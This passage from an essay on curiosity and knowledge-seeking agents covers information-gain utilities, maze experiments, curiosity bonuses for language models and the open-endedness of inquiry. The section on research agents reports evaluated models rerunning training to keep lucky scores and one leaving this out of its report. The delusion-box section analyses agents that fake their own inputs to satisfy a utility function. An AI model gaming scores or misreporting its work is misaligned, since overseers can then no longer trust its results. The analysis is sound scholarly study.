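Orseau's original agents look for observations that they consider improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two versions, one with utility $-\xi(e)$ and one with

$$u_{\text{surprise}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)$$

which is the agent's surprise in bits. (Strictly, both functions apply to the whole history of observations, but the surprise of a history is just the sum of the surprises along the way.)

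Looking for surprises is a good way to look for knowledge if nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an agent in a cave has eight equally likely maps, and each map fixes what it will see around the next corner. Two of them show a pool there. If the agent sees a pool, it gets 2 bits of surprise, because the probability was one in four, and it can rule out the other six maps. A less probable sight would have been more surprising and would have ruled out more maps.

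For environments that contain randomness, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced an agent that seeks information gain instead. Its utility is the fall in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

$$u_{\text{info}}(e) = H(w) - H(w'), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the agent's credences before and after the observation. In the cave, uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the agent again gets 2 bits. This agent is usually called the KL agent, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

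The two utility functions assign different values to tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair. Each result has probability one half, so a surprise-seeking agent gets one bit of utility from every toss, forever. The KL agent gets none, because no result changes its credences. The table shows this case and two others, with utilities in bits for the next toss.

| What the agent believes about the coin | Expected surprise | Randomness of the coin itself | Expected information gain |
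|---|---|---|---|
| It has two heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is equally likely to be two-headed or fair | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| It is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Expected surprise is the sum of the other two columns. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that this holds generally for an agent with ideal predictions. In the middle row, a result of tails would show that the coin is fair. The KL agent would then lose interest in the coin, while the surprise seeker would find it more rewarding than before. (The KL agent can't expect to gain more in total than the one bit of uncertainty it started with.)

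An observation can also leave an agent less certain. Suppose evidence lowers its credence in a theory from 0.9 to 0.5. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so by the formula above it has lost 0.53 bits, though most people would say it had learned something important. If we instead score the observation by the divergence of the new credences from the old ones, the agent gains 0.74 bits. The two measures have the same average over all the results the agent thinks possible, so an agent using either would choose the same experiments.

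The KL agent in effect scores its credences with the logarithmic rule and gives no question extra weight, so it values one bit of information about the mowers that cut Bob's lawn as much as one bit about gravity.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value they achieve eventually approaches the best possible. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that in random environments, noise distracts the surprise seeker from finding out which environment it is in.

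### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested the agents in a 10×10 grid maze. At each step an agent could move to a neighboring tile or stay put, and it could see only which of the four adjacent tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents weren't designed to maximize the reward, but they could observe whether it came. They planned six steps ahead by randomly sampling possible futures. The researchers measured the share of the maze each agent explored, averaged over 50 runs.

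The researchers gave the agents two hypothesis spaces. With the narrow one, an agent knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. Both surprise-seeking agents then stayed at the dispenser, because the random payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. The KL agent moved at random, since no action could teach it anything, and explored slightly more than the other two.

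With the broad hypothesis space, the agents were also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often each one gave a reward. All three agents explored more, and the KL agent did much better than the others. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining a little information from revisiting tiles, because each visit improved its estimate of whether the tile ever gave a reward.

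*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on the same software, describes a harsher test in which a tile next to the starting point produced random observations. Both surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the KL agent explored normally.

These worlds are tiny, and the agents were crude approximations of the ideal ones, but the results fit the theory. The KL agent's behavior also depended heavily on its hypothesis space. It had the same utility function in both mazes, but it kept exploring in one and wandered aimlessly in the other once it had found a single tile. Knowing only that it maximized information gain wouldn't have been enough to predict which it would do.

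### Rewarding progress instead of error

Calculating information gain exactly requires an explicit list of hypotheses and a credence in each, which is rarely feasible outside small mazes. Practical systems usually have a single model that predicts what will happen next and improves with training. The simplest curiosity reward for such a system is the model's prediction error, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. This reward works well where everything is predictable in principle.

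An agent rewarded for its prediction errors will keep watching a screen of static, because it can never learn to predict static. This weakness is known as the noisy television problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30×30 grid designed to create this problem. Each cell in the left half always displays the same 200-pixel pattern, while cells in the right half display random ones. Once an agent has learned the left half, only the right half still produces prediction errors.

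Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the model's improvement rather than its error. As Elmoznino and colleagues write it, the reward for an observation $s$ is

$$r = \log p_{\text{after}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)$$

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before it learns from $s$. If learning raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is one bit. A model can't improve at predicting static, so static earns nothing.

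Schmidhuber later generalized this to compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of everything it has observed. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 binary digits and discovers that they alternate. If it can write down this rule in 20 bits, its record shrinks from 1,000 bits to 20 and it earns a reward of 980. It would earn nothing for a random sequence, which it can't shorten, or for a sequence whose rule it already knew. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) summarizes the view as valuing patterns that are neither random nor trivial for the agent, and suggests that such an agent would come to study mathematics and physics because these help it compress what it observes.

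Compression progress fits some parts of inquiry better than information gain does. The agent could earn its 980 bits by thinking about old data, whereas an ideal Bayesian agent would already have noticed the pattern because it is logically omniscient. Compression progress also favors laws that cover many cases, as a score for accuracy does. It has the same weakness as that score, because the savings depend on which observations the agent happens to have collected.

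Learning progress is also hard to measure in a real system. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's error can stay level or rise while its parameters are changing in useful ways, so a reward based on the change in error would register no progress or negative progress. The paper treats learning progress as an abstract target and every existing measure as a proxy for it.

Elmoznino and colleagues looked for an easier-to-compute measure that uses in-context learning, the ability of a trained model to improve its predictions from the data in its input without further training. They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions will match expected information gain in every environment, even if the predictions are ideal. But in environments where an action's result doesn't depend on what came before, as in many planned experiments, some of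 their rewards approach information gain as the run gets longer, and agents they trained on such rewards learned to explore optimally in controlled tests.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few habitual approaches. Several research groups have added a curiosity bonus to prevent this.

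Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that are unlikely by its own standards. If the model writes an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a problem $q$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. If every token had probability 0.9 the bonus is about 0.1, and if every token had probability 0.5 it is about 0.7.

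A model that maximized this bonus alone could write improbable nonsense, much as a curious agent might watch static, except that the model can generate the noise itself. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. For example, if a correct answer gets 1, a wrong one gets −1 and the limit is one half, the most surprising wrong answer still gets only −0.5, while the least surprising correct one gets at least 1. They also shrink the bonus as training goes on. The method improved scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by about three points with both of the curiosity signals they tried.

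Other versions differ mainly in how they measure novelty. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps that the model considered unlikely, with a correction so that a few very improbable tokens don't dominate. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before and rewards rare approaches. Dai and colleagues had tried a simple form of counting and found that most answers fell into the same few categories. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) rewards prediction error in agents that use both images and language. It reports that the reward disappears early in training, which it calls curiosity drain and which is roughly the opposite of the noisy television problem, where the reward never disappears.

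In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this work isn't about curiosity. A bonus for improbable answers makes a model's output more varied, but it doesn't reward the model for learning how its environment behaves. By their definition, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain the improvement when the observations are no longer in its input. An open-ended curious agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

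Researchers could test agents built to seek information without looking inside them. For example, they could offer an agent two acts that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. This preference should disappear when they remove the agent's curiosity reward.

A few systems meet the conditions for curiosity about a given subject. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, *WorldLLM* (2025) keeps a set of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them as it observes results, and chooses actions using only an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked better as that reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery compares a language model's stated belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and looks for hypotheses where the belief changes most. It comes closest to choosing its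 own questions, but people still supply the datasets.

### The delusion box

An agent that can change its own inputs may be able to satisfy its utility function without doing what its designers wanted. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent can load a program into the box that can replace inputs from the world with any others the agent likes. They ask which of four ideal agents would use the box.

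A reward seeker gets its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes. It can program the box to display a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be its credence that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if we assume that the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

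$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 otherwise, that happens once it is two-thirds sure that there is a box.

A goal seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see a correct proof of some theorem. If finding a proof takes ten steps and using the box to fake the sight of one takes two, the agent will use the box once its credence that the box works exceeds $2^{2-10}$, or 1 in 256. The same applies to an agent whose goal is to observe an answer to a question, because its goal also depends only on what it observes.

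A prediction seeker gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated enough that it will make mistakes, so it programs the box to produce simple observations and never looks at the world again. This is a purer version of how Carr's biologist could burn the ecosystem to ash to make it easier to predict.

The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and faked observations don't help it do that. Suppose it begins with 1,000 equally likely environments, 400 of which contain a delusion box. It can learn that it is in one of those 400 by experimenting with the box. After that, it knows what any program it loads will display, so the display gives it no information about which of the 400 is real. It has to let real observations through to narrow them down to one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute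 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. For the knowledge seeker, they argue only that an idealized version, which already knows the true environment when it plans, won't use the box consistently. They expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

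The environments in the argument are also deterministic, and its knowledge seeker seeks surprise. In a world with real randomness, such an agent could program the box to let through only static. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well consider this a kind of self-delusion. The KL agent avoids this because static gives it no information about which environment it is in.

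Another possible loophole is forgetting. An agent that scored a point for everything it learned, and lost none for what it forgot, could erase its memory and learn the same things again for more points. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker has no reason to do this, because its utility depends only on how much it will know at one distant time, which also gives it a reason to stay intact until then. But these arguments assume that the agent cares about knowledge as the formula defines it. If engineers trained a system with a number meant to measure information gain, the system might learn to raise the number without gaining information, and the argument about the delusion box wouldn't rule that out.

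### Research agents and their scores

Most AI agents that do research today are language models that developers give a research task. The developers score the result by a proxy for good research, such as a benchmark number or a reviewer's verdict, and don't explicitly reward the agent for learning about the world.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignores how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a method that didn't improve performance.

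Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, which can raise a score by chance. If luck typically moves a result by one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true figure. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its final report. An agent that wanted to know how good its method was might also repeat the runs, but it would average the results instead of keeping the best one.

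Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without citing its source.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a benchmark. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

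The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but problems followed. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing would work. In fifteen rounds of review, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

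This isn't how a knowledge maximizer would behave. The agents had no other use for the leftover money, and by Oddie's theorem an inquirer who values accuracy should welcome free evidence that might change her mind. But the agents may have stopped because they couldn't think of a better experiment, or because they had little sense of how much they could do in a day. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. They also note that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result.

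Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents began with impressive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, though Epoch AI had caught the same model inflating its score. Both studies had very few runs, so the difference could be chance. Or the scoring may matter more than the model, since searching for lucky results helps much more when the work is scored by a benchmark than when an expert reads the paper. If so, how these agents are scored would predict their behavior better than whether they love knowledge in general.

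AI can still contribute a lot to research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's own work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same investigation that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But an agent can speed up research enormously by answering other people's questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people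 still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

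## Can a fixed utility function cover questions not yet thought of?

In the maze, the KL agent wandered aimlessly once it had found the dispenser, because it had nothing left to learn. The same can happen in far larger worlds, because an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to gain only a finite amount of information, however long it runs.

### Why information gain runs out

Suppose an astronomer thinks a faint light is equally likely to be a star, a galaxy, an asteroid or a comet. Her uncertainty, or entropy, is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. On the first night she sees the light move against the background stars, so she rules out a star and a galaxy, which gains her one bit. On the second night she sees a tail, which shows that the light is a comet and gains her the second bit. With a worse telescope, she might have needed a hundred nights to gain both bits, but no instrument or plan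 could get her a third.

To see why, let $H_k$ be an agent's uncertainty after $k$ observations. The information gain from each observation is the fall in uncertainty, so the gains from $n$ observations add up to

$$(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{n-1} - H_n) = H_0 - H_n$$

Everything in the middle cancels. The final uncertainty depends on what the agent observes, so the total it can expect before it starts is

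$$E[\text{total gain}] = H_0 - E[H_n] \le H_0$$

Uncertainty about which item on a list is true can't fall below zero, so the total reduction can't exceed the initial uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation to measure how much an agent has learned about its environment.

The limit is the same if we score each observation by how far it moves the agent's credences, since the two measures have the same average.

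*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this limit in a proof about an agent called Inq. Inq mostly pursues reward but sometimes explores, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Since there is only a finite amount of information to gain, its probability of exploring goes to zero. Inq can then keep collecting rewards, but an agent whose only goal was information would eventually have almost nothing to gain from any action.

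An inquirer could escape the limit if new questions kept adding to her uncertainty. But an ideal Bayesian agent never gets new questions in this sense, because its initial hypothesis space contains everything it will ever consider.

### Infinite uncertainty

The limit disappears if the agent starts with infinite uncertainty. An agent that knows it will play one of 64 arcade games can learn at most 6 bits about which game it is. Lu and colleagues point out that a robot that might have to work in any physical setting faces far more possibilities, and that entropy is typically infinite when the possible environments form a continuum.

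For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A hundred tosses give the agent about 2.7 bits of information about that chance on average, 10,000 tosses about 6.0 and a million about 9.4. Because the exact value has infinitely many digits, the agent can go on gaining information forever, but only by learning the same number more precisely.

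With an endless list of separate hypotheses, the limit depends on how quickly the agent's credence falls as the hypotheses get longer. Suppose each hypothesis is a string of binary digits, so there are $2^k$ hypotheses of length $k$, and the agent divides its credence in each length equally among them. Its uncertainty is 4 bits if its credence in length $k$ is $1/2^k$, but infinite if that credence is $1/(k(k+1))$. In the second case, identifying one string of length $k$ takes $k$ bits, so length $k$ adds at least $k \times 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/(k+1)$ bits to the uncertainty, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

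Both agents consider every string possible, and probably no evidence could show that either started with the right credences. Yet one can expect to gain only 4 bits of information in its whole life, while the other's expected gain has no limit. Cohen and colleagues had to make a similar choice of starting credences for Inq, and they gave complex hypotheses slightly less credence than usual. This made the entropy finite and the analysis easier.

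An agent with infinite uncertainty also can't always rank plans by their total expected information gain. Tossing one coin forever has an infinite total, and exploring the galaxy might too. The agent could instead compare how fast the two plans gain information, or it could choose what Lu and colleagues call a learning target, which takes only a finite number of bits to learn. If it has to bet on one of eight coins, for instance, it could aim to learn only which is most likely to land heads, which takes at most 3 bits. In their framework, information is a means to reward, so the reward helps select the target. An agent that wants information for its own sake has no separate reward to help it choose, and if it did choose a target, its inquiry would no longer be open-ended.

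### Ideas the agent doesn't have

An astronomer in 1950 could not have put quasars on her list, because nobody had thought of them yet. Quasars look like faint stars but are the extremely bright centers of distant galaxies. Evidence could shift her credence among the four possibilities on her list, but it couldn't raise her credence in quasars, because she had never assigned them one.

Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the agent's old credences the same. Suppose the astronomer has credence 2/3 that a light is a star and 1/3 that it is a galaxy. She then hears about quasars and gives that possibility credence 0.4. Under the rule, her credence in a star becomes 0.4 and her credence in a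 galaxy becomes 0.2, so she still considers a star twice as likely as a galaxy. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change too. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, because it explains the visit without an affair.

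The astronomer could set aside some credence in advance for "something I haven't thought of". This is sensible, but she couldn't update that credence in the ordinary way, because she can't say how probable her observations would be if an unknown hypothesis were true. She also can't work out how much she has to learn, because that depends on how many ideas the possibility covers. If she gives it a credence of 0.1, a thousand equally likely ideas would add about 1 bit to her uncertainty, and a million would add about 2. She might notice that every new telescope has revealed unexpected objects and infer that the next one will too. That would give her a good reason to build the next telescope but little help in deciding where to point it.

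New ideas are also a problem for information gain as a measure of progress. Suppose she is certain that the light is a star, and then realizes that there are eight equally likely kinds of star. Her uncertainty rises from 0 to 3 bits, so by this measure her good idea has lost her 3 bits of information. Finding out which kind it is would only bring her back to zero. If we counted only the gains, she could accumulate unlimited bits by inventing pointless distinctions and settling them.

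A utility function can apply to ideas that the agent doesn't have. Someone can want to meet interesting people without having a list of them, and a function that favors histories with more understanding could count understanding quasars even if it was defined before anyone had heard of quasars. But the agent can't calculate the expected utility of looking for new ideas in the ordinary way, because it can't list the possible outcomes.

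### Does a universal prior already contain every idea?

One reply is that an ideal agent never needs a new idea. Solomonoff's universal prior assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis, so it already includes a program that predicts how quasars will look, and the agent only has to wait for evidence that supports that program.

But a real agent can't run this method in full, so it has to search for good hypotheses. The set of all strings of letters contains the 1963 paper that identified the first quasar, but that didn't help astronomers in 1950 identify one.

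The prior may also omit some hypotheses. In the online discussion of Kaarel Hänni's *An Advent of Thought* (2025), the commenter TAG objects that nobody knows whether every hypothesis can be written as a program. TAG adds that a chimpanzee would never come up with general relativity, whatever evidence it saw, and that people could have similar gaps without being able to notice them.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses the grain-of-truth problem, which is that an agent's prior has to give some credence to what the other agents in its world will actually do. A universal prior provably gives no credence to a world containing another agent just like the one using it, because the prior covers only computable worlds and an agent that uses it is incomputable.

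Even if the truth is in the prior, an agent that chooses its own observations may never find it. A passive observer can overcome any bias in a universal prior with enough data, but *AIXIjs* describes a theorem that some of these priors leave an acting agent biased forever. For example, an agent that starts out nearly certain that leaving its cave would be a disaster may never go out and discover its mistake if it gets a decent reward inside. A knowledge seeker is less likely to get stuck, because once it has learned everything it can in the cave, even a small chance of learning something outside is better than staying.

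A universal prior also doesn't help with mathematics. An agent that uses it perfectly is logically omniscient, so it gains no information from proving a theorem. Measuring learning this way therefore leaves out everything mathematicians learn from proofs.

### Surprises that make sense in retrospect

We can define open-endedness without listing hypotheses at all. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

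- Novelty: for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a later artifact $T' > T$ with $E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$.
- Learnability: $E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

The first condition requires that there always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. The second requires that seeing more artifacts always make the later ones easier to predict. A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer knows that static is random, later static is no harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the new ones.

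The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might not find it novel. The observer's memory also matters. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles. Once her memory is full, she starts to forget earlier articles, and she finds the one on the chain rule harder because she has forgotten what a derivative is.

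A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent trained on a changing selection from 25 billion simulated tasks, kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month before the novelty leveled off.

This is a fixed standard that covers questions nobody has thought of, because the observer doesn't need to know what is coming. But how interesting an artifact is depends entirely on how the observer measures error, and she has to choose the measure without knowing anything about the system. If she measures only how well she predicts the shapes of wings, a better engine won't count as interesting. Choosing the measure is much like setting the weights that epistemic utility theory leaves open.

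An agent that wanted to maximize open-endedness would also need a way to rank open-ended systems, since the definition only determines whether a system is open-ended. Even slight novelty can satisfy the first condition. For example, expected errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on would satisfy it, because they always rise, even though they never reach 2.

### Is mathematics infinite?

Hänni makes the stronger claim that mathematics and thinking are infinite endeavors. An endeavor is infinite in this sense if, after any finite amount of progress, more progress remains than has been made. Having infinitely many things left to do isn't enough. If the first discovery is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total is 2, and the first three discoveries already make up 1.75. If every discovery is worth 1, more progress always remains than has been made, however many discoveries someone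 makes.

By this standard, the agent with 4 bits of uncertainty has a finite endeavor, even though it has infinitely many hypotheses. Estimating the coin's unknown bias is probably a finite endeavor too, because nobody cares about the thousandth decimal place. Hänni measures progress by importance, so the claim about mathematics is that the theorems and concepts nobody has found yet will always be worth more in total than those already found.

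Hänni argues in *infinitude spreads* that if an endeavor is infinite, then so is working out how to do it. For example, if mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to think. Hänni lists how to assign probabilities and what valuing is among the problems that may never end. If Hänni is right, an inquirer that kept getting better at thinking might revise or abandon expected utility theory, and after that no utility function chosen at the start would describe the inquirer well.

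Hänni acknowledges giving little argument for the starting premise that mathematics is infinite, and says that whether it is infinite depends on how we measure progress. Mathematics is finite for someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem. There clearly seems to be more interesting mathematics left than people have done so far, but it might seem that way even if the supply were finite and very large.

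The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, accepts that there may be endless mathematics and endless strategies for doing it. But he thinks a short, understandable learning algorithm can find all of them, and that the human genome builds one into the brain. The algorithm doesn't have to be the best possible. For example, if ideal settings had let the game-playing program AlphaZero master its game after 20 million practice games instead of 40 million, training would have been only about twelve hours shorter.

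Hänni replies that it matters how quickly a system can prove things, not only whether it eventually will. A program that checks every string of symbols in order will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. People also acquire much of their ability to learn after birth. Language is an obvious example. Hänni compares knowing a newborn's learning algorithm to knowing the laws of physics: galaxies follow from those laws, but someone who knew only the laws still wouldn't understand how galaxies form. (Hänni does accept that copying a newborn's mind onto a computer is almost certainly a finite problem.)

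Byrnes and Hänni could both be right about utility functions. Developers might only have to write a short objective to start an endless inquiry. But if most of the inquirer's methods and concepts come later, knowing the objective wouldn't help developers much in predicting what the inquirer will be studying in a hundred years.

### Always better to wait

If there is always more to understand, the value of understanding may have no upper limit, and then a maximizer may have no best plan. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of capacity, such as computers or laboratories. Each year it can either double its capacity or use all of it on a single study, which yields as much understanding as the agent has capacity. Running the study after $n$ years yields $2^n$. Whatever year the agent picks, waiting one more year would double the yield, so it always has a reason to wait. But if it always waits,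 it never runs the study and gains no understanding, which is the worst possible result.

The table shows the expected value of spending after different numbers of years, with several changes to the example.

| Years of growth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Each year's delay cuts value by 60% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
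| 5% risk each year of losing everything | 1 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 13 | 25 |
| Same risk, with bounded utility | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Discounting, which gives less weight to later results, solves the problem only if the discount is steeper than the growth. If capacity doubles every year, each year's delay has to cut the value by more than half. With a cut of 60%, the agent spends immediately, but a discovery six years away is worth less than half a percent of the same discovery today. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent's effective horizon as the point after which so little weight remains that the agent mostly doesn't care what happens. If we set that point at about 1% of the total weight, this agent's horizon is five years, which makes it a poor choice for understanding the universe.

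A risk of losing everything doesn't solve the problem unless it is just as severe. With a 5% annual risk, waiting another year still multiplies the expected value by 1.9. A plan to wait a hundred years then beats every shorter plan, although the agent has only a 0.6% chance of surviving that long.

The last row of the table uses a bounded utility function, $x/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the amount of understanding, so utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. With a 5% risk each year, the agent should spend after four years. With no risk there is still no best year, but spending after ten years brings utility within a thousandth of 1, so waiting longer adds very little.

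The drawback is that further understanding eventually adds almost no utility. With one unit of understanding, the agent would accept up to a 25% risk of losing everything for a chance to double it. With a thousand units, it would refuse even a one-in-a-thousand risk. The agent therefore becomes extremely cautious as it learns, however much it still has to learn.

The example may be wrong to separate growing from understanding. Hänni's *thinking (ever better) will continue* asks whether history could naturally consist of a period of getting smarter followed by a period of using the results. In inquiry, growing and understanding are hard to separate, because much of an inquirer's capability comes from what it has already understood.

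So suppose the agent uses a fixed share of its capacity for inquiry every year, and only the rest doubles. If it uses half, its capacity grows by 50% a year. If it uses a tenth, its capacity grows by 90% a year. It now gains some understanding every year, but it can't choose between the two plans by comparing their totals, because both are infinite. It could instead prefer the plan whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The one-tenth plan overtakes the one-half plan in the tenth year and stays ahead. But a plan that uses a hundredth eventually overtakes the one-tenth plan, and so on for ever smaller shares, while a plan that uses nothing for inquiry still yields no understanding.

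A ceiling on utility avoids this, but it conflicts with the idea that inquiry is infinite. Once the agent has more than half of the maximum utility, it has less left to gain than it has already gained, so its endeavor is finite by its own measure. Hänni suggests that the measure of progress might change with one's current understanding. An inquirer who kept revising her measure could always have most of the work ahead of her, but she would not be maximizing a fixed utility function.

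## Can resolving a philosophical question be a goal?

Observation rarely settles a philosophical question. Someone who wonders whether free will is compatible with determinism, or whether pain is bad in itself, mostly has to think. Expected utility theory has trouble modeling this kind of inquiry because its ideal agent never needs to think.

### An agent with nothing left to work out

Under the laws of probability, if one claim implies another, an agent must be at least as confident in the second as in the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every other claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it zero probability, so in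 either case it has nothing to calculate.

Many philosophical claims are necessarily true if they are true at all. For example, if free will is compatible with determinism, this is presumably so in every possible world. In standard models, a claim is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a claim that is true in all of them gets a credence of 1. The ideal agent is therefore certain of the right answer before it starts, so it would give up nothing to learn it, whether it values answers as a means or for their own sake.

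In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Rosa argues that the possible-worlds model misses what deduction contributes to "armchair inquiry", Rosa's term for inquiry that needs no new information. In that model, inquirers make progress by eliminating possibilities, but deduction eliminates none beyond those their information already rules out. For example, someone who reads that a museum has 17 rooms with 23 paintings in each already has the information that it has 391 paintings, but not in a form she can use to answer "How many paintings are there?" On Rosa's view, working out the total gives the reader new fine-grained information, which is content together with the words or symbols that carry it, although the content stays the same.

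This explains what she gains, but to judge whether the gain is worth the effort, she also needs credences in answers she hasn't reached yet.

### Credences for someone who hasn't finished thinking

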